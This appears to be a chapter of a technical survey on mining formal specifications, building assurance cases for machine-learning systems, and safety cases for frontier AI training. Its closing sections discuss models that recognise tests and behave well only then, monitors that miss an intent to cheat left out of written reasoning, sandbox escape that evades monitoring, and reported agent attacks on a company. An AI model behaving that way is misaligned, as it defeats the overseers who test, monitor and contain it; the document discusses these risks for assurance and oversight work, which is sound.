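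## Mining specifications from data, networks and text

The uses described so far rely on a specification that somebody has written. If there isn't one, engineers can mine it from traces, demonstrations, a trained network or text. A monitor or verifier can use a mined specification like any other, even if it doesn't describe the behavior people want.

### From traces

The simplest miners take a set of traces and a template, which is a formula with a blank, such as G(d ≥ c), and find the strictest value of c for which every trace satisfies the formula. Here, that value is the smallest gap d in any trace. Five toy-car trips with smallest gaps of 3, 2, 4, 2 and 5 give c = 2. Adding a near-collision with a gap of 1 would lower c to 1, and adding a collision with a gap of 0 would lower it to 0, so the mined specification would permit collisions.

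Without labels, the miner can't distinguish good trips from bad ones. If someone labels the near-collision as unacceptable, the miner can search for a value of c that separates it from the other trips, which gives c = 2 again. But the labeler must already know what is acceptable.

A limit mined from a few good trips may also be too strict. If the limit comes from five trips, the sixth has at most a one in six chance of falling below it, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. If it comes from 99 trips, the chance for the next trip is at most one in 100.

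A template with two blanks may have no single strictest answer. In the toy car's first trace, the speeds are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. This trace satisfies the template F[0,T](v ≤ s) with s = 2 and T = 3, with s = 1 and T = 4, and with s = 0 and T = 5. None of these three formulas implies another, so someone has to choose one or keep them all.

LTL miners fill templates with events. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and the template is "no call to b before a call to a". The miner tests all 380 ordered pairs of tools and keeps the rules that hold in every trace. Some will hold by coincidence. If every trace contains one call to each tool in random order, a given rule holds in all of five traces with probability 1/32, so about 12 meaningless rules survive. With 20 traces, almost certainly none do. A rule can also pass because it never applied. For example, "every refund above $1,000 gets a second approval"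 holds in any set of traces without such a refund.

A miner can also learn an automaton without a template. Suppose three recorded sessions of a refund agent are "verify, refund", "look up, verify, refund" and "look up, look up, verify, refund". A basic algorithm works as follows:

1. Arrange the sessions in a tree, so that sessions with the same beginning share a path.
2. Merge states that are followed by the same possible next events. The start and the state after one look-up are both followed by "look up" or "verify", so they become one state.
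3. Merge further states until each event leads from a state to only one other state. Here the state after two look-ups joins the first two.

The resulting automaton has three states and accepts any number of look-ups, then a verification, then a refund. It generalises sensibly to sessions with five look-ups. But it rejects sessions with a look-up after verification, and sessions in which a customer asks about a product and leaves, only because neither appears in the data. If one recorded session contained a refund without verification, the automaton would accept that too.

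### From demonstrations

A demonstration is a trace from someone trying to do a task well, so it also gives information about what they avoided. In the corridor robot example, suppose the parcel is on square 0 and the address is on square 4. An expert starts on square 2 and moves through squares 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. This demonstration satisfies two possible specifications, "reach the address" and "fetch the parcel, then reach the address".

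The learner chooses between them by computing how likely the demonstration is under each specification. Of the 64 possible sequences of six left or right moves, 29 reach the address at some point, but only one fetches the parcel first. If an expert picks at random among the sequences that satisfy the specification, the demonstration has a probability of 1/29 under the first specification and 1 under the second, so the second explains it better.

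The specification "Make exactly these six moves" explains the demonstration equally well, so the learner also has to favour simple specifications. The demonstration can't show whether the robot has to avoid the closed zone on square 5, because the robot had no reason to go there. If the learner leaves this rule out, a robot on another map might take a short cut through a closed zone.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward, rather than a specification, from demonstrations. As the delivery task showed, a reward for each square can't express "parcel first", and many rewards fit the same behaviour because of shaping bonuses. Several formulas can also fit the same demonstrations, but each has a fixed meaning that people can inspect and extend with a clause such as "and never enter the closed zone". If they add two rewards together, a large gain on one can outweigh a violation of the other.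 Dantas and colleagues call automated mining from demonstrations nascent, at least for language-model agents.

### From a trained network

Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that mines rules from a network's activations. A rule has the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the output has this property". The tool finds rules in four steps:

1. Run the network on representative data. Record the activations of one layer and whether each output has the property.
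2. Train a decision tree to predict the property from the activations.
3. Turn each path that has no exceptions in the training data into a rule.
4. Measure the rules on new data, and ask a verifier to prove the rule that covers the most training examples.

On a small digit classifier, one rule for the digit 5 covered 78% of the relevant test images without an error, and the verifier Marabou proved it in 15 seconds. The rule concerns a layer with ten neurons, apparently the output layer, and requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202 and eight of the other nine to stay below 1,779. The network chooses the digit with the highest output, so if this is the output layer, these conditions already rule out eight of the nine other digits, and the proof establishes little more.

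A rule for the digit 2 taken from the previous layer is more informative but harder to prove. It covered 18% of the relevant test images and was right for 95% of the images it matched. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the remaining three. Both checks apply only to pixel values and activations within the ranges found among the rule's training examples.

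Gopinath and colleagues also tried CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They recorded 263,168 activations for each of 497 images and mined a rule for when CLIP classifies an image correctly. The rule had no exceptions in training. Their test percentages imply that it accepted 69 of 100 correctly classified images and 34 of 49 misclassified ones, or 69% of each. This suggests that the result is less promising than they believe. With so many neurons and so few images, a decision tree can easily find neurons that separate the training images by chance.

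In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) mine one pattern of on and off neurons per class. They aim to prove that every input with the pattern gets the same label, whereas monitors use similar patterns to flag unfamiliar inputs. A neuron must be on if it is on for at least a share δ of the class's training images, and off if it is on for at most 1 − δ. Suppose four neurons are on for 100%, 97%, 40% and 2% of the images. At δ = 1, the pattern only requires the first to be on. At δ = 0.95, it requires the first two to be on and the fourth to be off.

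Adding up their results for the ten digits of the MNIST test set gives the following trade-off:

| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 0 |

Geng and colleagues report that a verifiable pattern covered up to 84% of test images. This figure is probably for the digit 1, whose pattern at δ = 0.99 matches 959 of 1,135 images. Small neighbourhoods around the training images, the usual regions for proofs of local robustness, covered none. But one test image labelled 7 matches a verified pattern for 1. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the data, and they may be right, but the proof only establishes which digit the network outputs, not whether that digit is correct.

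A specification mined from correct labels can disagree with the network, which makes it more useful for finding errors. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) trains a decision tree on inputs and their correct outputs, and each leaf becomes a box of inputs with an expected output. On a task that involved predicting a connection's data rate from four earlier measurements, hand-written specifications covered 41% of the test data and were right for 90% of the cases they covered. AutoSpec's specifications covered almost all the data but were right for only 72%, so even a network that predicted every rate correctly would violate them in the other 28%. On a task with 4,096 inputs, AutoSpec's specifications were right for 43%.

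Jin and colleagues also give each specification a statistical guarantee of accuracy. All of AutoSpec's specifications passed the follow-up test of this guarantee, even on the task where they were right for only 43% of cases, because the guarantee counts every input outside the box as a success. A box that contains 0.1% of the data and is wrong about all of it would have an accuracy of 99.9%. The specifications still helped to find a real fault. When the researchers verified a small network against them, one counterexample showed the network predicting a steep fall in the data rate after a steady rise.

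Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and update an internal memory, so an automaton is a natural description of them. A learning algorithm runs the network on chosen sequences to see which it accepts, and builds a small automaton that fits the results. It then searches for a sequence that one accepts and the other rejects, uses it to correct the automaton, and repeats. Suppose a network should flag refunds without verification, but its memory loses a verification after 30 further calls. A search that stops before testing sequences of more than 30 calls would miss this fault, and the automaton would describe the intended rule instead of the network's actual behaviour.

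None of these methods can define a stop sign in terms of pixels. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) uses a second network as part of the specification. If this network detects a stop sign, the driving network must slow the car down. A verifier can check this rule because it only concerns the outputs of the two networks. However, a counterexample may be an error by either network, and a stop sign that both networks miss doesn't violate the rule. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training the two networks on different data, and suggest that regulators could supply the specification network.

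### From natural language

Many requirements already exist in plain language, and a language model can translate them into logic. A translation can be syntactically correct but have the wrong meaning. For example, "no refund before verification" might become ¬r U v, which also requires verification to happen eventually. A program can compare a translation with a correct formula by searching for a trace that satisfies only one of them. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) does this with Spot, a tool for LTL. Some studies have no such check. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026), which deals with a logic about what groups of agents can achieve, uses a language model to judge the translations, and its judgments can also be wrong.

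*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests how well language models translate descriptions into PDDL, a language for planning problems. In PDDL, a domain file lists the possible actions, and a problem file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model receives the domain file and a description such as "invert each stack of blocks", and writes the problem file. A checker then adds the facts that the goal implies and tests whether renaming the objects can make the file match the correct one.

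Without examples or extra training, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote files that had valid syntax 96.1% of the time and that a planner could solve 94.4% of the time, but only 24.8% were correct. A version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that the researchers had trained for the task did best, with 34.2% correct. The other models were o1-mini and two smaller versions of Gemma 2. Many errors came from declaring object types in domains that have none, so the low scores partly reflect confusion between versions of PDDL. The test also covered only three simple domains.

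These models are now old, and newer results are mixed. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Each got 92–96% of 90 goals right. But the models only had to write the goal, not the objects or the starting state. Half of the goals were impossible to express in the given domain, and for those a model only had to recognise this. Each model still wrote a goal for two to four of these 45, which could lead a planner to do the wrong thing.

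In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had models write whole problem files. Their system accepts a file if it has valid syntax, fits the domain, has a valid plan and passes review by a second language model. Otherwise it prompts the model for a correction, up to twice. Accepted files could still differ substantially from the reference files. Most runs used GPT-4.1-mini, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern. Some of the differences may be harmless, because the strictest comparison can reject a file that describes the same problem in another way.

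Results for LTL vary just as widely. The table includes three systems that combine language models with other components, from *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), *LTLGuard* (2026) and *GinSign* (2025).

| Study | Output | Model or system | Correct syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | planning problem | GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Balyo and colleagues | planning goal | six models from 2025 | nearly 100% | 92–96% |
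| *NeuroNL2LTL* | LTL | its own system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard* | LTL | Qwen2.5-14B with added checks | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| *GinSign* | LTL | its own system | – | 93–98% |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, but *GinSign* identifies one reason for the low scores. An earlier system, Lang2LTL, got the structure of every formula right. When each phrase also had to match the correct symbol in the target system, its accuracy fell to between 39% and 74%. A translator can correctly express that one event must happen before another and still link an event to the wrong sensor or tool.

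### Checking a translation

Outside a benchmark, there is no correct formula to compare with, so users need other checks. One is back-translation, which turns the formula back into plain language without using the original requirement. For ¬r U v, this gives "a verification must happen, and no refund may happen before it". The first half wasn't in the original requirement, so the user can spot the mistake. But if the same language model translates in both directions, it may make the same mistake twice. Translating each operator with a fixed phrase avoids this but produces clumsy text. The user also has to notice the difference, and in experiments people often misjudged temporal-logic specifications, even in English.

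Another check is to ask the user questions before choosing a formula. For example, "no refund before verification" might require one verification per session or one per refund. A program can find a trace that only one formula allows, such as "verify, refund, refund", and ask the user whether it is acceptable instead of showing both formulas. Dantas and colleagues describe systems that ask the user to clarify requirements, and conclude that this reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them.

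Users can also write test traces before the translation. For the refund policy, "look up" and "verify, refund" should pass, while "refund" and "refund, verify" should fail. The formula ¬r U v wrongly rejects "look up". These tests catch only mistakes someone anticipated, and these four traces would not show whether the agent verified the right customer.

### Described and intended behaviour

Even a perfect miner recovers only what its source contains. If a bank always refused applicants from one district, a miner will find this rule in the bank's records, and a verifier may prove that the new loan model follows it. Mining a rule from a network and then proving it for the same network is even more circular. If the network labels every faded stop sign as a speed limit, a proof that it follows this rule can be valid even though the label is wrong.

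Written requirements have the same problem because people leave out exceptions. "While the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds two metres" is easy to translate correctly. But a car that meets this requirement can't enter a garage, and whoever wrote it probably didn't intend that.

Mined specifications are still useful for detecting changes in behaviour. In a regression test, engineers mine rules from the old version of a system and check the new version against them. If the old toy car never came closer than 2 and the new one reaches a gap of 1 on the same test trips, the engineers should find out why. The change may be an improvement, such as more accurate parking, so they must decide whether to fix the car or update the rule.

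The same comparison can detect changes in use, but a single violation is weak evidence of change. Even if nothing has changed, about ten of the next 1,000 trips may violate a limit mined from 99 trips. Fifty violations among those 1,000 would be a good reason to investigate.

Mined rules can also serve as drafts for human review, since people often find it easier to object to a concrete rule than to write one from scratch. An engineer who reads "the gap is always at least 1" may ask why it isn't 2, and trace the limit to the recording of the near-collision. Each draft should therefore come with the traces that determined its limits and the number of cases it applied to. The engineer can then exclude the near-collision, set the limit at 2 and record the reason.

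## What each use contributes to an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It informs the decision on whether the system may go into service. Many engineers call it a safety case, a term that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines in nearly the same words. Safety-critical industries used such cases long before machine learning.

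### Claims, evidence and assumptions

An assurance case starts with a claim about a system in a particular setting and splits it into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. Suppose a company wants to show that the toy car, with its shield, will not hit a parked obstacle on a test track. It needs at least five smaller claims:

- G(d ≥ 1) is the right requirement for this track (evidence: a review by engineers).
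- The shield enforces G(d ≥ 1) in its model (a proof).
- The car and the track behave like the model (brake tests).
- The sensors report the gap and speed correctly (calibration measurements).
- The car runs the software that the engineers analysed (a comparison of the files).

Any claim without evidence is an assumption, for example that nobody will push the obstacle towards the car. The case should list its assumptions so that a reviewer can reject them or ask for evidence.

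If the company is 95% confident in each of the five claims, its confidence that all five hold could be as low as 75%, because the five 5% doubts may add up. Making the proof perfect would raise that minimum to only 80%, so another day of brake tests is probably worth more than a better verifier.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes and cables whose developers drew such a tree. Their evidence included simulations, runtime monitoring and verification of the neural networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar.

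The evidence should also cover how the network was developed. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) divides this process into data management, learning, verification and deployment. A proof belongs to the verification stage and can't make up for mislabelled training images. Test data must also be independent of the training data, or good results may only show that the network has memorised its examples.

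### What each use can support

The last column of this table lists defeaters, which are facts that would remove the support even if the evidence is genuine. "Proof" means a proof under the listed assumptions.

| Use | Claim it can support | Kind of support | Main assumptions | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | The system fails in this scenario | example | the simulator is accurate here | the failure doesn't occur on the road |
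| Random testing | Failures are rarer than a bound (3/N after N clean tests) | probability | independent tests that match real use | a software update, or conditions missing from the tests |
| Temporal monitoring | This run has met or broken the specification | proof for one run | correct readings | a sensor or perception error |
| Conformal prediction | Few runs are declared safe and then fail | probability | new runs resemble the calibration runs | a change in conditions |
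| Activation monitoring | An input that raises an alarm is not close to any training input | proof of unfamiliarity, not of a wrong output | boxes with room for small changes, and errors that come from unfamiliar inputs | an error that raises no alarm |
| Shielding | The policy stays safe, or below a risk limit | proof | an accurate model and correct readings | an event missing from the model |
| Enforcement on tool calls | No permitted call breaks the policy | proof | a complete trace and true arguments | an invented argument, or a script's hidden effects |
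| Explaining a prediction | These features guarantee this output | proof for one input | the verifier analyses the deployed network | a change outside the region it covers |
| Explaining behaviour over time | This decision caused the violation | proof within a model | the right inputs may vary | a wrong model, or a reader who misunderstands |
| Training | Violations became rarer in tests | example | the reward or loss matches the specification | violations that the tests missed |
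| Mining | This rule fits the data | example | the data show acceptable behaviour | a fault in the data |

Only random testing and conformal prediction directly give a failure probability to compare with a tolerable limit. A probabilistic shield also gives a number, but it bounds the risk only within the model. Falsification mostly provides evidence against the case, because it produces counterexamples.

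Explanations contribute the least before deployment. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe compares one kind to an aircraft's flight recorder, which helps investigators after an accident but doesn't really improve assurance. A formal explanation can be more useful if the claim concerns a single decision, for instance that a patient's skin tone did not affect a diagnosis.

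### When the monitor and the system fail together

An assurance case can combine several uses, but its author has to be careful when multiplying their failure rates. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and a monitor misses 5% of failures and triggers a reliable backup for the rest. The rate of failures that nothing catches is

(controller's failure rate) × (share of those failures that the monitor misses).

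If the controller and monitor fail independently, the rate of missed failures is 0.0001 × 0.05 per hour, or 5 per million hours. But the 5% may come from tests with artificial faults, and the formula requires the share of the controller's real failures that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses half of those, the rate is 0.0001 × 0.5 per hour, or 50 per million hours, ten times higher.

Engineers who test a runtime monitor by injecting faults at random times can underestimate how many of the controller's real failures it will miss. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving time, and the monitor misses every fault in fog and 5% of faults in clear air. The engineers will measure a miss rate of 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 6%. But if fog also makes the controller more likely to fail, 47% of its real failures might happen there. The monitor would then miss 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.05, or about half,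 of the real failures.

A shared sensor makes such dependence likely, because one dirty lens can corrupt the input to both programs. Shared training data have a similar effect. If the data contain no overturned lorries, the controller may fail to brake for one and the monitor may not flag the error. Separate data would help, but some scenes are hard for any network, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Conventional programs can also fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written from the same requirements, and the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

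An error in the specification can be a common cause of failure in every tool that uses it. If the refund formula doesn't check whose identity the agent verified, a test generator finds no violation, the monitor raises no alarm and the enforcer allows the refund. Dantas and colleagues make a similar point about language-model agents, where errors in translating a policy and errors in enforcing it compound. Agreement among the three tools is therefore weak evidence if they all use the same formula.

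Measuring the dependence requires real failures. By the 3/N bound, the monitor would have to catch about 60 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5%. At one failure per 10,000 hours, collecting them takes about 600,000 hours. Simulated failures are quicker to collect, but the simulator has to reproduce the fog and its effect on both programs. Without such evidence, the only failure rate that is safe to claim is the controller's own, one per 10,000 hours, because the monitor might miss every failure.

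Engineers can at least look for shared causes. Farrell and colleagues describe a mine-inspection drone whose developers carried out a dependent failure analysis, which looks for events that could disable several protections at once. The drone has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. Engineers could check whether dust thick enough to cause a failure would also blind the sensors the drone needs for the return. Using radar for the monitor and a camera for the controller removes one shared cause, and a mechanical speed limit depends on neither sensor.

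### Standards for aircraft and road vehicles

Civil aviation bases software assurance on precise requirements that engineers can trace through the design to the tests. Under the DO-178C guidelines, tests of the most critical software must make every decision in the code, and every condition within it, take each possible outcome. Goodloe, who works at NASA, notes that this coverage, like line coverage, is easy to reach for a neural network but not very meaningful. Formal methods can also earn certification credit, and the DO-333 supplement describes how formal analysis can replace some of the tests. But both testing and formal analysis need a precise requirement, which an image classifier still lacks. Goodloe therefore recommends starting with problems such as collision avoidance, where conventional systems exist and engineers know how to write the specification.

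Goodloe found no regulatory guidance in civil aviation for AI whose behaviour is unpredictable at certification. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has begun to fill this gap. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and discusses both formal methods and checks that inputs stay within the intended operating conditions. The agency then formally proposed rules in November 2025.

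ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run-time assurance, gives monitors the most direct credit. It covers arrangements like the Simplex architecture, in which the safety argument depends mainly on the monitor, the switch and the backup, so developers need to show less about the complex function.

For road vehicles, UL 4600 calls for a safety case from the developer of an autonomous product, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for an assurance argument about a vehicle's AI components. Both largely leave the developer to justify how much a proof or a monitor contributes to the case. An earlier road standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian because it was never good enough. Bensalem and colleagues complain that the guidelines and standards offer only high-level principles and leave concrete methods open to interpretation.

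The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. An automatic system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't react, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. The system guards against errors by a human pilot, not a neural network. Its task is also easier than protecting a car in traffic, because the ground doesn't move and climbing is almost always a safe response.

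Researchers have applied the same design to a neural network for avoiding mid-air collisions. A monitor evaluates the network's flight plan, and a decision program can switch to a backup plan. They generated the decision program from a formal specification, with a proof of correctness for each step, and checked the whole arrangement with a solver. These proofs support the switching logic, but the assurance case would still need evidence that the monitor receives correct positions.

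### How strong the research is

The study of the collision avoidance network is one of 46 in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a 2026 review by Newcomb and Ochoa. They selected the studies from 916 search results for work published between 2020 and mid-2025. Only seven of the 46 explicitly discuss their limitations, and six more do so partially. The networks in the studies are small or medium-sized, many evaluations use narrow benchmarks without real-world validation, and nearly all the studies apply formal methods only after training.

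The review's 46 studies cover only part of the field, because papers had to match search terms such as "testing" and "safety-critical", and the review excluded preprints. Only one of the studies has shielding as its main method, although there are many more papers on shields. But the selection criteria probably don't explain the lack of real-world validation. One of Farrell and colleagues' case studies is a robot arm for removing space debris. Its monitors detected injected faults, but experiments on a physical testbed revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation.

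One study in the review offers a way to include the simulator's error in the assurance case. It estimates how bad the worst robustness values are likely to be, then adds an explicit allowance for how far real runs could differ from simulated ones. Someone still has to bound that difference, but a reviewer can at least see the allowance and dispute it.

The evidence on language-model agents is weaker still. Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims from their survey with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence. Each claim started at "High" and lost one level for each of four possible problems: weak studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. Seven claims ended at "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These ratings are, if anything, generous, because GRADE normally starts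 observational studies at "Low".

The two claims rated "Moderate" are that no agent scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models write syntactically correct LTL more than 90% of the time. Neither is evidence that a formal method makes an agent safer. The claim that enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains got the lowest grade. A company should therefore not expect the same benefit in another business without testing it, although the grade doesn't cast doubt on Agent-C's proof.

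The survey's summary also calls for some caution, because it lists "enforcement reduces safe success" as the claim behind the verifier tax, but the verifier with the safety rules did not lower safe success in that study. One reviewer did the original screening, though three authors later repeated it and agreed well.

### Provable guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers think advanced AI should be proved safe before anyone uses it. Their main argument is that testing relies on the system behaving in use as it did when tested, whereas a proof covers behaviour that nobody has tried. A highly capable model might recognise a test and behave well only during it, and it might act too fast for people to correct it.

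*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, combines a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Supporters suggest that an AI, rather than people, could find these proofs and a small, trusted program could check them, so nobody would have to trust the AI that found them. A huge network might not need to be verified itself if it writes a controller together with a proof, because the checker would only have to examine the controller.

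The most serious objection is that the specification and the world model are hard to write. "Do no serious harm to people" is even harder to define than a stop sign. The world model has to be broad enough to be realistic but narrow enough for a proof, and achieving both is already difficult for traffic. Bensalem and colleagues add that a perfect model for a real application seems unlikely because failures of learned models are so easy to find. They propose statistical guarantees for the components, which engineers would combine into a claim about the whole system.

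Supporters can reply that a useful specification need not cover every harm. A power grid controller could be proved to keep voltages within limits, using a world model with ranges of probabilities, as robust shields do. If a monitor detects that the world no longer matches the model, the system could switch to a safe fallback. This works only if the mismatch is detectable and a fallback exists. Supporters also have a fair point against relying on statistics alone: if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the tests no longer represent its use, and the statistical guarantee fails in the case that worries them.

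Proof seems realistic for narrow controllers and for the software that limits what an AI can reach. For a general assistant that talks to people and acts on the internet, nobody has a specification that would justify calling the assistant safe if it were proved to meet it. A rule that allowed only provably safe systems would therefore forbid most current uses of advanced AI. Some supporters of such a rule may accept this, but developers and governments would have to agree to it.

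### Safety cases for training runs

A developer may need an assurance case long before it releases a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September.

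The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and should track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and pause a run automatically when a monitor detects a serious problem. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use inside or outside the company.

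*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe from arguments that safeguards would prevent one or that the model wouldn't try. The attack on Hugging Face makes it harder to argue that a model lacks the capability, so a safety case has to rely more on safeguards. The paper described the methods for making safety cases as early-stage.

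Some safeguards can have formal specifications. For example, "no agent in training reaches the live internet" is a safety property that a program can check against network traffic. "The model does what its developers intend" has no formal specification, so the case for alignment has to rest on tests and human judgement.

By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process. The report describes several layers of protection that reduce dependence on any single safeguard, but the layers can still fail together. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and OpenAI notes that a model is harder to monitor if that reasoning leaves out an intention to cheat. A model looking for a way out of its sandbox might leave that out too, so containment and monitoring could both fail. OpenAI already has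 its strongest models try to break out of the sandbox. To test whether the two safeguards fail together, OpenAI could have the models try to escape without alerting the monitor and count how often they succeed.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). One suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity may help compare models' capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often a monitor misses a violation, so the threshold would also need the other evaluations that OpenAI mentions.

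In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would be a huge improvement on current practice. Much depends on who reviews the cases. OpenAI's November post names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as reviewers, whereas a passenger aircraft maker has to convince an outside regulator.
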